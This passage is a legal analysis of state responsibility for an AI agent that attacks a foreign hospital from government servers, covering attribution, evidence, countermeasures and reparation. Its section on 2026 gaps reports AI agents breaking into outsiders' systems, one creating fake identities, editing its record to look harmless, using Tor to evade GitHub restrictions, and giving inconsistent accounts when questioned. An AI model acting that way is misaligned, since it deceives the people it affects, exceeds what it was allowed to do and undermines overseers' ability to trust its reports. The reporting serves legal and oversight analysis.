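Under Article 47, if several states are responsible for the same wrongful act, the injured state can invoke the responsibility of each. It cannot recover more than its total loss, and a state that pays may have a right to recover from the others. If the states committed different wrongs that contributed to the same harm, as when C attacks and A fails to stop it, each is responsible for its own conduct.

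The table applies these rules to the €40 million loss, with additional invented facts.

| Who did what | B's claim against A | B's claim against the other state |
|---|---|---|
| A's ministry and C's intelligence service ran the agent together | €40 million | €40 million from C, but no more than €40 million in total |
| C ran the agent on rented servers, and A first learned of it from B's notice | €28 million, for failing to stop it after hour 24 | €40 million from C, with the same limit on B's total recovery |
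| A knew C's plan and supplied the servers to help | The loss its help caused, and at least €28 million if it also failed to stop the agent | The same |
| A private tenant ran the agent, and D had not regulated the developer | €28 million | Uncertain, and only for loss that D's failure caused |

If A knowingly helped, the compensation it owes may depend on how easily C could have found other servers. Under the commentary, an assisting state does not have to compensate for the wrongful act itself if the act would clearly have happened anyway. A will rely on this rule if C could have quickly rented the same computing power elsewhere. B will answer that C wanted government servers because nobody would block their traffic.

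### Contracts with vendors

A's contract with the developer may make the developer liable for everything the agent does, but that does not bind B, which never agreed to it. Even a treaty cannot impose obligations on a third state without its consent, so a purchase contract cannot either. Article 32 also prevents A from relying on its domestic law to avoid making reparation, so A cannot tell B to wait for the outcome of a lawsuit against the developer.

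The contract may still let A recover what it pays. A could sue for breach of a promise that the agent was safe, for concealing a known danger, or under a clause requiring the developer to cover claims by others. A's chances depend on the contract's terms and governing law. Rossini (2026) warns in *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* that important gaps remain in legal liability for AI agents, especially where model developers are concerned.

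In the ministry variant, suppose the contract caps the developer's liability at €2 million and excludes harm that occurs after a customer turns off the safeguards. If A has to pay B €40 million, A can recover at most €2 million under the contract, and nothing if its staff turned off the safeguards. In the tenant variant, A should check its rental agreement, because the company that ran the agent may also owe it compensation.

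## Proving the claim when records are missing or withheld

The results so far depend on facts that State B may be unable to prove. State A owns the servers, employs the people who know what ran on them, and decides how long to keep the logs. B has the traffic that reached the hospital and whatever the agent left behind there. If B cannot show who started the agent, it gains little from the rule that a ministry's conduct is an act of the state.

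### Who has to prove what

The party that asserts a fact has to prove it. The International Court of Justice (ICJ) applies this rule to attribution as well as to breach. In its genocide case against Serbia, Bosnia asked the court to reverse the burden of proof on attribution, and the ICJ (2007) refused. So B has to prove that A's staff ran the agent, that officials directed the company that ran it, or that A knew about the agent and failed to act. B also has to prove what the agent did and what damage it caused. A has to prove any excuse, such as force majeure.

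A does not have to show who else might have run the agent. If A only denies running the agent, B's evidence has to prove the claim by itself. But if A says that intruders planted the agent, A is asserting a fact, and a tribunal will expect some evidence, such as a login from an unfamiliar address. In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania suggested that somebody had laid the minefield only after the explosions. That would mean the British ships had struck two mines that were not part of the minefield but were of the same type and close together, in a channel that the Royal Navy had already swept. The ICJ (1949) found this too improbable to accept and noted that Albania had offered no evidence for it.

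### How firm the proof must be

Bosnia argued that it had to prove its case only on the balance of probabilities, because it alleged a breach of a treaty, not a crime. Serbia replied that such a grave charge required proof beyond reasonable doubt. The Court held that claims of exceptional gravity require "fully conclusive" evidence, and it applied the same standard to attributing such acts. For the claim that Serbia had failed to prevent and punish genocide, it required "a high level of certainty" appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.

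The Court did not explain how much less certainty the second formula requires, and it has no settled standard for ordinary breaches, so a claimant can only estimate what standard its own accusation must meet. In 1949 the Court considered it exceptionally grave to accuse Albania of arranging with Yugoslavia to mine the channel. An accusation that a ministry deliberately disabled intensive care and killed patients would probably be treated as equally grave. A less serious accusation is that a ministry's office agent strayed into a hospital network and copied files, or that officials took forty hours to disconnect a server.

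B's case is therefore harder to prove if it alleges the most serious version of events. A tribunal may accept less certainty when the alleged violation of sovereignty was unintended.

Opinio Juris' *From Fact Finding to Fact Proving at the ICJ* (2026) describes the Court's approach to evidence as structurally designed to make findings of genocide rare. Two reasons are the "fully conclusive" standard and the Court's practice of inferring genocidal intent from circumstantial evidence only if no other inference is reasonable. B would face a comparable difficulty if it had to prove a hidden purpose, for example that A wanted to coerce it.

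The 2007 wording may no longer be the Court's latest. According to IIMM's *ICJ*, a case page from the United Nations' investigators for Myanmar, the Court announced that it would give judgment in The Gambia's genocide case against Myanmar on 19 November 2026. A lawyer relying on the 2007 standard should check it against that judgment.

The Court is cautious about evidence that a party prepared specially for the case or that comes from a single source. It prefers evidence from the time of the events, given by people with direct knowledge, and pays particular attention to admissions against a state's own interest. The hospital's logs from the night of the attack should therefore count for more than a report that B later commissions from a security firm. The UK AI Security Institute's published account of its July 2026 incident would be unusually strong evidence against the United Kingdom, because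 in it a government body describes its own failures.

### Inference when the host controls the evidence

In the Corfu Channel case, Albania's control over its waters allowed Britain to rely more on indirect evidence, though it did not shift the burden of proof to Albania. The International Court of Justice reasoned that a state's exclusive control of its territory often leaves the victim unable to obtain direct proof, so the victim should have "a more liberal recourse to inferences of fact and circumstantial evidence". A host state may also have to give an explanation. It cannot simply reply that it knows nothing, and up to a point it may have to describe the inquiries it made.

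The Court lets a claimant rely more on inference when direct proof is unavailable, but the inferences must still leave no room for reasonable doubt. It gives special weight to a series of linked facts that leads logically to a single conclusion.

The Court relied on two such series to find that Albania had known about the mines. The first concerned Albania's behaviour. Albania watched the channel closely and had fired towards foreign ships. When the Royal Navy cleared the mines without permission, Albania protested to the United Nations about the British ships but not about whoever had laid mines in its waters. Greece set up an inquiry into the explosions, but Albania did not. The Court thought this behaviour would make sense if Albania knew about the mines and wanted the circumstances to stay secret.

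The second concerned what Albanian lookouts could have seen. Experts estimated that the minelayers had spent at least two hours in the area, and the nearest mine was only 500 metres from the coast. On a moonless night in January 1949, the experts had a blacked-out motor ship sail past one of the lookout posts, and observers on shore clearly saw and heard it.

B could build a similar case from A's behaviour after the notice. It would be suspicious if A protested when B blocked A's server addresses but never asked who had put an agent on those servers, or if A opened no investigation. A tribunal could also order a modern version of the night test, in which experts replay the recorded traffic through the ministry's security software to see whether the traffic triggers an alarm.

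In *Corfu Channel*, Britain failed to prove by circumstantial evidence that Albania had colluded with Yugoslavia. Britain pointed out that the two were allies and that, among Albania's neighbours, only Yugoslavia was said to have mines of that type. The Court found that this led to "no firm conclusion". The Court's approach therefore helps B more with a claim that A failed to act than with a claim that A ran the agent.

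The reason for the rule may also apply less strongly to AI agents. Albania alone controlled its coast, but a foreign developer or cloud company may hold some of the evidence about an agent. If B could have asked the developer for the prompts but never did, A will say that B cannot blame its lack of proof on A's exclusive control.

### Documents that a state refuses to produce

A may admit that it has the records but refuse to hand them over. Serbia gave Bosnia minutes of its Supreme Defence Council with passages blacked out, and said the Council had classified them as military secrets. Bosnia asked the Court to order full copies. It also argued that Serbia's refusal should reverse the burden of proof, especially on attribution.

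The Court did neither, pointing out that Bosnia had extensive evidence from other sources, above all the records of the Yugoslavia tribunal. It added only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the Court might be free to draw its own conclusions. Under its Statute, the Court can call for documents and take "formal note" of a refusal, but a formal note is a weak sanction.

In the *Corfu Channel* case, Britain withheld documents. Albania complained that British warships had been sent to spy on its coastal defences, and a British captain's report on those defences mentioned orders known as XCU. The Court asked for the orders. Britain refused on grounds of naval secrecy, and its witnesses would not answer questions about them. The Court said it could not draw conclusions from the refusal that differed from those supported by the actual events. It accepted that the ships' passage had been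 innocent, so the refusal did not harm Britain's case.

There are sensible reasons not to reverse the burden of proof automatically when a state withholds records. A government that refuses to release server logs may be hiding an attack or protecting the way it detects foreign spies. If every refusal reversed the burden, a state could make an accusation with little evidence, demand its rival's secrets and win when the rival refused, because the rival would then have to prove that it had not done something, which is often impossible.

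The Court's reasoning in 2007 still allows B to argue that the Court should infer more from A's refusal, because Bosnia had a large archive to draw on, whereas B may have nothing except what A holds. B's argument will be stronger if its notice at hour 20 asked A to preserve the logs and A deleted them anyway. Routine deletion before any complaint would support a much weaker inference.

B's best evidence could come from spying on A's networks, so B may also have secrets to protect. Nayak and colleagues think a workable system would need a rule excluding claims that rest on classified evidence the accused state cannot test. They suggest sealed submissions to protect intelligence sources, but acknowledge that they have not drafted the evidentiary standard. The exclusion rule would be fair to A, but it would sometimes force B to choose between exposing a source and losing the case.

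### What the location of the server proves

Rule 7 of Schmitt's *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare* (2013), the predecessor of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, treats an operation's origin in government infrastructure as only "an indication that the State in question is associated with the operation", which is not sufficient evidence for attributing the operation to the state. Before computer networks, people could usually assume that whoever used a state's military equipment was acting for that state. The manual rejects that assumption for computers because outsiders can take them over.

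Context can weaken the indication. If a criminal group has repeatedly hijacked a government's machines, another attack from those machines may point to the group. Attackers also use spoofing, or faking the identity of another person or organisation. The experts say this problem was relevant to the incidents in Estonia in 2007 and Georgia in 2008.

Rule 7 covers machines that a government leases as well as those it owns, but only if their use is non-commercial. In the tenant variant, a company may be using the ministry's servers for its own business, so they might not count as governmental infrastructure. B would then lose even the indication. Rule 7 also excludes operations merely routed through a government's machines. Under Rule 8, the location of those machines is not sufficient for attribution, and the experts do not treat it as an indication.

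The 2015 and 2021 reports of two United Nations groups of governmental experts take a similar position. Both say that an activity's origin in a state's territory or infrastructure "may be insufficient in itself" to attribute the activity to that state, and that accusations against states should be substantiated. Unlike Rule 7, the reports do not distinguish a ministry's server from a private one in the country, and they do not describe origin as an indication of the state's involvement. But the word "may" allows that location could be enough in some cases, which Rule 7 rules out.

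*Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (Malik, Nayak and colleagues, 2026) quotes the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* as calling an operation's origin in government infrastructure "usually insufficient evidence" for attribution. The three formulas differ slightly, but B should not expect to prove attribution with server addresses alone under any of them.

### Records that identify the operator

To prove more than the server's location, B needs records that show whether the ministry ran the agent, rented out the machines, tolerated somebody else's agent, or had its machines hijacked. The table lists the most useful records.

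| Record | What it can establish | Who usually holds it | How it is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployment order | Who decided to run the agent, and why | The agency or company that ran it | Officials approve the run orally or classify the order |
| Prompts and settings | What goal the agent had, and whether anyone named the target | The operator, and often the developer if the model is an online service | The holder deletes them after a short period, or somebody edits them |
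| Access logs | Which accounts started, changed or stopped the agent | The server's owner or the cloud company | The system overwrites them, or an intruder erases or forges them |
| Billing and contracts | Who paid for the machines and the model | The landlord, the tenant, the developer and their banks | The operator uses a stolen account, free computing time or a shell company |
| Network traffic | Where commands came from and where data went | The host, internet providers and the hospital | Providers keep it briefly, or encryption and relays hide its content and origin |
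| Model version | Which model ran, and whether anyone had altered it | The operator and the developer | An automatic update replaces it, or the developer deletes an old version |

If the ministry ran the agent, records should show that staff accounts started it and that the ministry paid for the model. If the ministry only rented out the machines, there should be a lease, regular payments and logins by the company's employees. B would then look for messages in which officials discussed the target. Signs that the ministry tolerated the agent include a security alert that somebody closed without acting on it, or an earlier complaint from another victim. Signs of a hijacking include a new administrator account, commands from an unfamiliar address, and software that is not in the ministry's inventory.

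A single record can mislead. In an access log, an intruder with a stolen password looks like a member of staff. Investigators can compare the login with the building's entry records and the employee's shifts, and check whether the account was active in two places at once. A deployment order can also mislead, because the ministry may have approved an agent for office work that was unrelated to the one that attacked the hospital.

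Prompts are especially important if a company ran the agent, because Article 8 requires the state's instructions or control to relate to the conduct in question. "Get into this hospital" and "find valuable medical data" are both instructions, but the second leaves the agent to choose the victim. *Direct Causation in International Humanitarian Law* (Saito, Godsoe and Phan, 2026) calls this property the granularity of the goal and classifies AI-mediated operations on a five-level scale. It argues that existing technical instruments for governing AI do not log or report this granularity. The paper is about when civilians lose protection in war by taking part in hostilities, but the same gap would hurt B, because a log might record every command the agent ran and still omit how precisely a person had described its goal.

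Public evidence about past operations suggests that good records will be rare. Nayak and colleagues scored eleven well-known cyber operations on how well they could be audited afterwards. A system scores 0 if no log of its individual actions survives, and 1 if a body outside the unit that deployed it can review complete logs. The Volt Typhoon intrusions into American infrastructure scored 0.70, and none of the other ten scored above 0.35. These scores are illustrative. Nayak and colleagues used the lower score where public reports lacked the relevant information, so the scores may partly measure secrecy rather than missing logs, though both often hinder an injured state equally.

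### Gaps that appeared in 2026

Even a cooperative holder of records can miss an incident. On 30 July 2026, after searching about 141,000 transcripts of its Claude models' work, Anthropic (2026) reported three incidents in which the models had gained unauthorised access to outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. In August it found a fourth incident, from January, in a set of transcripts that the first search had missed. It found them only because it was gathering records for METR, an organisation that was going to investigate independently.

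Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first scan flagged, and the company found no other cases of similar or worse severity. If a ministry says it searched its records and found nothing, B should therefore ask which records it searched, how it searched them, and whether an AI model did the searching.

If disclosure is late, the victim may already have deleted its own evidence. OpenAI told Australia about the break-in at the Medicare statistics portal 84 days after it happened. A victim that kept its traffic logs for 60 days would have deleted the relevant ones by then and would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

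A company may have no legal duty to report an incident, because reporting laws usually apply only above a certain level of harm. Under California's 2025 law on frontier AI, for example, losing control of a model is a reportable incident if it causes death or bodily injury. If an agent breaks into a foreign website and copies some files, the harm will often fall below such a threshold.

An agent can also hide its origin. In the AISI incident, an agent created several fake identities to persuade a software project to accept malicious code. When somebody challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered adopting a new identity. It also used the Tor network to get around restrictions on GitHub. A project maintainer looking only at those accounts would have had little reason to suspect a British government server. AISI could reconstruct the events because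 it had kept transcripts of the runs.

A model's written reasoning is poor evidence of why it acted. Anthropic originally said that its models had attacked real targets because they believed they were in a simulation, but later concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based on what Claude said it believed. In tests based on the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 still took offensive actions when investigators made it clearer that the systems were real, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. When questioned afterwards, it gave inconsistent answers, and it admitted possible harm more readily if told that outsiders would not see its reply.

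If A produces a transcript in which the agent writes that the hospital is a simulation, a tribunal should not treat that statement like testimony from an honest but mistaken employee. B should not rely on a transcript in which the agent names an official as its boss, either. The actions, account names and times in a transcript are easier to check against other records than such statements are.

The model's full reasoning may not be available. Developers often give outside evaluators and customers only a summary of it, written by another model. If A's ministry used a foreign company's online service, the ministry may have only the summary to hand over, and that may leave out the sentence that matters. Anthropic gave METR much wider access, including transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interviews with employees who were allowed to share confidential information. An injured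 state has no comparable right of access to a foreign company.

An independent report like METR's could still help a tribunal. In its 2005 judgment on Congo's claims against Uganda, the ICJ gave weight to a commission of inquiry's findings because judges had cross-examined people directly involved. METR's investigators are not judges and do not cross-examine witnesses, so their report would probably carry less weight than the commission's but more than a company's account of its own conduct.

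### The Tripartite Attribution Framework

Malik and colleagues restate a proposal, the Tripartite Attribution Framework, that divides the proof of an autonomous cyber operation into three levels:

- Technical attribution identifies the state whose system carried out the operation. It requires several independent pieces of forensic evidence that point to the same state, none of which would be enough alone.
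- Operational attribution identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system, using a documented record of the authorisation.
- Command attribution asks whether the commander knew or should have known what kind of acts the system would carry out, and failed to take reasonable measures against unlawful use.

A finding at one level does not imply a finding at another. Keeping the levels separate is useful because governments and journalists often move from "the malicious code resembles that state's earlier code" to "its government ordered the attack" without noticing that they have skipped a step. Considering the second level also leads investigators to the deployment record, which is the best evidence against a ministry.

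The framework, however, is too demanding as a test for state responsibility. B can rely on Article 4 without naming the commander or finding a written order if other evidence shows that A's staff ran the agent. The third level comes from Article 28 of the Rome Statute, which governs the criminal responsibility of individual commanders. If a tribunal required all three levels, a government could avoid responsibility by giving its orders orally.

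In the framework's own examples, Malik and colleagues consider the technical evidence strong for Stuxnet, resolved for NotPetya (the destructive program that spread from Ukraine in 2017) and weak for Volt Typhoon. They find no public evidence that satisfies the second or third level in any of these cases. Yet they conclude that legal attribution is eventually resolvable in two of them, which is hard to reconcile with those findings.

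The analysis of NotPetya relies heavily on a 2020 American indictment of six Russian military intelligence officers, which describes reused code and infrastructure that overlapped with an earlier intrusion. But in 2007 the ICJ declined to give weight to the charges in the Yugoslavia tribunal's indictments, because they were only one party's allegations. The court would probably treat a national indictment at least as cautiously. A claimant would have to produce the forensic evidence behind the charges.

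The framework is best used as a checklist for investigators. It does not cover a host that failed to act, so it does not help prove what A knew in the tenant and intruder variants. It also does not set a standard of proof that a court could apply, and Malik and colleagues say they do not claim to advance the evidentiary standards themselves.

They also propose a notification rule that could create better records. Within 72 hours of authorising certain offensive systems, a government would have to tell a legislative committee that can receive classified material the scope of the targets and the foreseeable side effects. That would leave a dated record outside the ministry, although B would not normally be able to see it. They examined six national oversight bodies and think at most one, the American congressional intelligence committees, could lawfully receive such a notification today. The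 others lack the mandate or generally cannot examine operations still in progress.

### Which gap defeats which claim

The missing record matters only if B's chosen claim depends on it. The table applies this to the invented case, on the assumption that no other evidence fills the gap except where noted.

| What B lacks | Claim that the ministry ran the agent | Claim that officials directed the tenant | Claim that A failed to stop the agent |
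|---|---|---|---|
| The deployment order | Survives if logs and payments point to staff | Little effect | No effect |
| Prompts and officials' messages | Survives, but B may be unable to prove a purpose such as coercion | Usually fails | No effect |
| Access logs and payment records | Usually fails, unless a written order or an admission survives | Weaker, because B may not be able to identify the people involved | No effect |
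| Traffic linking the attack to A's servers | Usually fails | Weaker, but clear written instructions could be enough | Usually fails |
| Proof that A received the notice | No effect | No effect | Fails unless B shows that A should have known anyway |
| Evidence that A could have isolated the servers | No effect | No effect | Usually fails |

B already has much of the evidence it needs for the last column. It recorded the traffic and sent the notice, and A's disconnection at hour 60 is some evidence that A could have acted earlier. For the first two columns, B mostly needs records that A, the tenant or the developer holds.

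### An illustrative calculation

A calculation with invented numbers shows why server evidence helps but rarely settles who ran the agent. Suppose that before looking at the evidence, an analyst thinks there is a 30% chance that the ministry ran the agent, which is odds of 3 to 7. For each new piece of evidence, the analyst multiplies the odds by how many times as likely that evidence would be if the ministry had run the agent as if it had not.

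| Evidence | How much likelier if the ministry ran the agent | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| The attack appears to come from the ministry's servers | 3 times | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| Deployment logs name ministry staff | 12 times | 108 to 7 | 94% |

The server evidence makes it slightly more likely than not that the ministry operated the agent. The deployment logs raise that probability much more, because they would seldom show ministry staff starting the agent if a tenant or an intruder had run it.

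The multiplication works only if the two pieces of evidence are independent of each other, both if the ministry ran the agent and if it did not. They may not be, because an intruder who controlled the server could also have forged the logs stored on it. If that possibility made the logs only twice as likely under the ministry explanation, the final probability would be 72%. If the supposed deployment logs merely repeated the server addresses, they would add nothing and the probability would stay at 56%. Logs kept by the foreign developer would be more useful, because an intruder in the ministry's systems could not easily change them.

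The factor of three for the server evidence also depends on the alternatives. It makes sense when somebody might have faked the ministry's address from elsewhere. But if everyone agrees that the agent was on the ministry's servers and disputes only whether the ministry, a tenant or an intruder ran it, the address is equally likely in each case. The server evidence then leaves the probability at 30%, and the deployment logs raise it to 84%.

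International courts do not calculate this way. The ICJ has not attached a percentage to "fully conclusive", so 94% would not necessarily meet that standard, and 56% would not automatically be enough for a less serious claim. Judges have no accepted way to choose the starting figure. If the analyst had started at 10% instead of 30%, the same server evidence and logs would have produced 80%. A could fairly object that choosing any starting figure means treating it as a suspect before B has proved anything.

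## What the injured state can demand and do

A court may take years to weigh the evidence, but State B has to respond while the agent is still inside the hospital's network. Its options range from a request for help to the use of force. The riskier ones require B to be right about what State A did, because an otherwise lawful step may be unlawful if A is not responsible.

### Notice and a formal claim

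B loses almost nothing by notifying A at hour 20, and it should use the notice to ask A to preserve its logs. If B doesn't know whom to call, it can use the directory of national contacts for cyber incidents that the United Nations launched in 2024. B doesn't need to accuse A of anything yet, and probably shouldn't. In the tenant and intruder variants, A has done nothing wrong before hour 24, and an accusation may prompt A's officials to consult lawyers before technicians.

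In a formal claim, B states which breach it alleges, what A must stop and what reparation it wants. A's duty to repair the harm arises automatically from the wrongful act, but B can lose the claim by waiving it or waiting too long. The commentary in Crawford describes the *Tagliaferro* case, in which the umpire admitted a claim 31 years after the injury because the claimant state had given notice of it immediately. B should therefore put its claim in writing early, even if it can only estimate the sum.

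### Retorsion

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no obligation. B could expel A's diplomats, end voluntary aid or impose sanctions that no treaty forbids. Stroppa's *Autonomous cyber capabilities and unilateral measures of self-help against malicious cyber operations* gives two American examples. The United States attributed the hack of Sony Pictures to North Korea and the hack of the Democratic Party to Russia, and it responded by removing diplomats and imposing new sanctions. On its own network, B can also slow the hostile traffic or divert the agent to a decoy system.

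B can use retorsion without proving attribution, or even that anyone broke the law. If B blames the wrong state, it has damaged a relationship but owes no compensation. But a government with few ties to B may not care.

### Countermeasures

A countermeasure is an act that would normally breach B's obligations to A, such as suspending landing rights that a treaty gives A's airlines. The Cyber Law Toolkit's *Scenario 05* sets out the conditions, which come mainly from Articles 49 to 53 of the ILC Articles:

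- A must already have committed a wrongful act against B, and B must aim to make A stop or repair it, not to punish A (Article 49).
- As far as possible, B must choose a measure that lets it resume performing its own obligation later (Article 49).
- B may not use force, violate fundamental human rights or breach the inviolability of diplomats and embassies (Article 50).
- The measure must be commensurate with the injury, taking into account the gravity of the wrong (Article 51).
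- B must first call on A to comply. It must also announce the countermeasure and offer to negotiate, unless it has to act urgently to preserve its rights (Article 52).
- B must stop once A has complied. It must also suspend the measure if the wrongful act has ceased and a tribunal that can bind both states has the dispute before it, provided A takes part in good faith (Articles 52 and 53).

Canada, Israel, Norway, the United Kingdom and the United States prefer their own approaches to notice in cyber cases, partly because a warning could expose B's methods. Stroppa thinks B must still call on A to stop, even when time is short.

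B's response does not have to be a cyber operation. According to the commentary, however, a countermeasure is more likely to be proportionate if it concerns the obligation that was breached or a closely related one. The commentary cites the 1978 *Air Services* arbitration. France had stopped an American airline from switching to a smaller aircraft in London on its way to Paris. The United States responded by moving to ban some Air France flights, and the tribunal did not find this clearly disproportionate.

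In the tenant and intruder variants, B would be responding only to A's failure to act. Some governments accept that a state may respond to such a failure. In the positions that CCDCOE collected, Denmark says that a breach of due diligence may lead to countermeasures, and the Czech Republic reserves a response for a "manifest violation". B would have to keep its measures proportionate to A's delay, not to the whole attack. If B itself had denied that due diligence binds states in cyberspace, it would have trouble identifying the breach it was responding to.

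If B lacks the means to act, it may want an ally to act for it. Article 54 leaves open whether an uninjured state may take countermeasures on another's behalf. Estonia says such countermeasures are allowed, and New Zealand has shown some support for that view. France rejects it, and Canada does not yet see enough state practice to support it. An ally can always help with retorsion.

### Acting against the wrong state

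Under the commentary, a state that takes countermeasures on its own assessment of the facts "does so at its own risk". Under the toolkit's strict version of this rule, B itself commits a wrongful act if it takes countermeasures against a state that did nothing wrong, even if B's mistake was reasonable.

In the invented case, the lawfulness of B's measure depends on when B acts. Suppose B suspends the landing rights at hour 22 because it believes the ministry ran the agent, but intruders had planted it. B's measure would be unlawful because A had committed no wrong by then. If B had waited until hour 30, A would already have failed to stop the agent, so B could defend a modest measure even though it had misidentified the operator.

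### Necessity and self-defence

B may be able to plead necessity where it cannot take countermeasures, because necessity does not require a prior wrong or a known culprit. Otherwise the test is as strict as when A pleads it. Stroppa reports that, according to the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, an attack on critical infrastructure could qualify if it severely affected public health. A hospital losing its intensive care systems is a plausible case, but a hospital losing only its billing records is not.

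Self-defence requires an armed attack, which is a higher threshold than a wrongful act. When Stroppa wrote, no state or international organisation had publicly said that any cyber operation, including Stuxnet, had met that threshold. B should not consider force over a financial loss of €40 million. If the agent had killed many patients, B would have a serious argument for self-defence, but it would still have to show that force was necessary, which would be very difficult once A had disconnected the servers.

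### Whether B may enter A's servers

B knows which machines the agent is on. By hour 40, with A still silent, B's technicians may propose logging in and stopping the agent themselves.

B may not need to justify such an entry on the British view of sovereignty, but it does on the French view. It can argue that the entry is a countermeasure in the ministry variant, and it can plead necessity in all three variants. It can also argue that stopping one process intrudes less than suspending a treaty and directly ends the harm.

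If state B, the injured state, enters state A's servers to stop the agent and pleads necessity, A has good objections. B may have misread the logs. It cannot see what else runs on those servers, which may include ambulance dispatch, and it may destroy evidence of who started the agent. The plea of necessity also fails if B had another way to protect itself, and B usually has one, because the hospital can block A's addresses or disconnect the affected systems. A might also mistake the entry for the start of an attack.

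The toolkit describes a less urgent entry, in which a fictional state secretly searches computers in the country it suspects of attacking its companies, and finds that some of the activity came from that country's military headquarters. The toolkit concludes that the search was a lawful countermeasure because the suspected state had committed a wrong, although the victim did not know this when it began the search. That seems generous, because a countermeasure is supposed to induce a state to comply, and it is hard to see how a secret search for evidence does so. The reasoning also makes the legality of the search depend on what the searchers happen to find.

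B has the strongest case for entering A's servers if patients are in danger, blocking has failed, A has ignored the notice, and B does no more than stop the agent. Outside those conditions, B would be taking a large legal risk to stop the agent sooner, which A could have done by unplugging a cable.

### Automated self-help

Some governments are developing defensive software that can strike back without human input. Stroppa argues that such systems cannot lawfully carry out countermeasures or necessity measures, because they cannot determine whether an act was wrongful, which state was responsible or what response would be proportionate.

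AI agents have become much more capable since then, which weakens the technical part of this argument but not the legal part. B still has to call on A before taking countermeasures, and France says that invoking necessity is a political decision for each case. Attackers also route operations through other people's machines, so a system that strikes the apparent source may hit a clinic in a third country. Two automated systems could then retaliate against each other before any official had read the first alert.

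If B's defensive agent damaged A's servers, B would be the operator, and it could not avoid responsibility by denying that it designed or controlled the agent, just as A's ministry cannot.

Stroppa would allow autonomous systems to carry out retorsion, as long as the retorsion clearly does not risk breaking the law. One of her examples is a system that gains access to the adversary's network but leaves officials to decide whether to use that access. France would consider even gaining the access a violation of sovereignty. Blocking and diverting traffic on B's own network is safer to automate.

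### Reparation and causation

Under Article 31, a responsible state must make full reparation for the injury its wrongful act caused. Reparation can take three forms:

- Restitution restores the earlier situation. A could delete the patient records its ministry had copied, or hand over the key to locked files.
- Compensation covers financial loss. It can also cover patients' suffering and the intrusion on their private lives.
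- Satisfaction covers what money cannot repair, usually through an acknowledgement or apology, or a court's declaration that the state broke the law.

None of these is meant to punish. B also has to prove a "sufficiently direct and certain causal nexus" between the wrong and the loss. This is easy if the ministry's agent broke into the hospital, but harder if A only failed to stop somebody else's agent. The two leading cases on failures to act reached opposite results.

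In the *Corfu Channel* case, Albania had to compensate Britain in full although it had not laid the mines. The commentary draws from such cases the general rule that a state does not owe less because somebody else also caused the damage, unless part of the damage can be separated out. In Bosnia's genocide case, Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the massacre at Srebrenica, but Bosnia received a declaration instead of compensation. The Court could have awarded compensation only if it had been sufficiently certain that the genocide would have been averted if Serbia had done what the law required. Serbia had influence over the killers, but nobody had shown that using it would have been enough.

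The cases differ in whether the action the state failed to take would have worked. A warning would probably have kept the British ships out of the minefield, whereas an appeal from Belgrade might have been ignored. Disconnecting a server is more like the warning, because the agent cannot refuse. But if copies of the agent were already running elsewhere and would have done the same damage, B's claim is more like Bosnia's.

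### Congo v. Uganda

The International Court of Justice's *Armed Activities (Judgment)* (2022) is the fullest recent guide to calculating compensation. It concerns the damage Uganda caused in the Democratic Republic of the Congo between 1998 and 2003. The Court had held Uganda responsible in 2005 for invading the country, occupying its Ituri district and supporting rebel groups elsewhere.

Uganda relied on the Srebrenica ruling to argue that third parties would have caused the damage in Ituri even if it had taken the necessary measures. The Court rejected the comparison because Uganda had occupied Ituri. For injuries there, Uganda had to prove that a particular injury was not caused by its failures as an occupier. Outside Ituri, Congo had to prove that Uganda's support for a rebel group was a sufficiently direct and certain cause of each type of damage.

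B should prepare to prove causation itself. It might argue that A should have to disprove causation, because a ministry controls its server room at least as completely as an occupying army controls a district. The analogy is reasonable, but the Court based its reasoning on the special duties of an occupying power.

Congo's evidence of the amount was thin. To estimate civilian deaths, it took a study's estimate of 3.9 million excess deaths, rounded it to 4 million, divided by ten out of caution, and multiplied by 0.45 for Uganda's share, which gave 180,000. The Court said that the 45 percent, which was supposed to reflect the territory under Ugandan influence, had "no basis in law or in fact". The Court settled on roughly 10,000 to 15,000 deaths, according to *The International Court of Justice's 2022 reparations judgment in DRC v. Uganda* (Jaber, 2025).

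The Court did not require Congo to identify every victim or building, and it accepted less rigorous proof of the amount than of responsibility. It awarded what it called global sums, set within the range the evidence suggested and adjusted for fairness: $225 million for damage to persons, $40 million for property and $60 million for natural resources. It awarded nothing for harm to the economy as a whole, because Congo had not shown a direct enough link or offered even a usable rough estimate. The total of $325 million was less than 3 percent of the $13.5 billion Congo had claimed.

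Jaber criticises the Court for not explaining how it reached these figures and for using one sum to cover deaths, injuries, sexual violence, child recruitment and displacement. Judge Yusuf considered the award reasonable on the evidence, while Judges Tomka and Daudet thought it too low for five years of unlawful force.

B cannot count on the same flexibility. The Court described global sums as exceptional and had in mind a long war that had destroyed much of the evidence. A hospital can keep invoices, staff rosters and records of cancelled operations, and a tribunal will expect to see them. B should also leave out vague losses, such as reduced public confidence in its health system.

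### What B can claim

B's starting figure is still €40 million if the agent's acts count as A's, or at most €28 million if A is responsible only for failing to stop the agent after hour 24. Both figures hold only if B can prove its losses and did nothing to make them worse.

Even an innocent victim has to take reasonable steps to limit its losses. B knew the server addresses by hour 20, so A will ask why the hospital did not block them. If the hospital could easily have done so, B cannot recover the losses that blocking would have prevented. Blocking may not have been that simple, because the agent kept changing its route or had already taken over machines inside the hospital, but B should have evidence of that. The table shows how hypothetical complications would change the claim, assuming losses after hour 24 built up evenly.

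| Complication | If the agent's acts are A's | If A only failed to stop it |
|---|---|---|
| None | €40 million | €28 million |
| €10 million of the later loss came from files the agent had locked before hour 24 | €40 million | €18 million |
| The hospital could easily have blocked the agent from hour 30 | About €16.7 million | About €4.7 million |
| Copies on servers outside A's control would have caused the same later loss anyway | €40 million | Possibly nothing beyond a declaration |

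In the second row, isolating the servers at hour 24 would not have unlocked the files, so A's delay did not cause that part of the loss.

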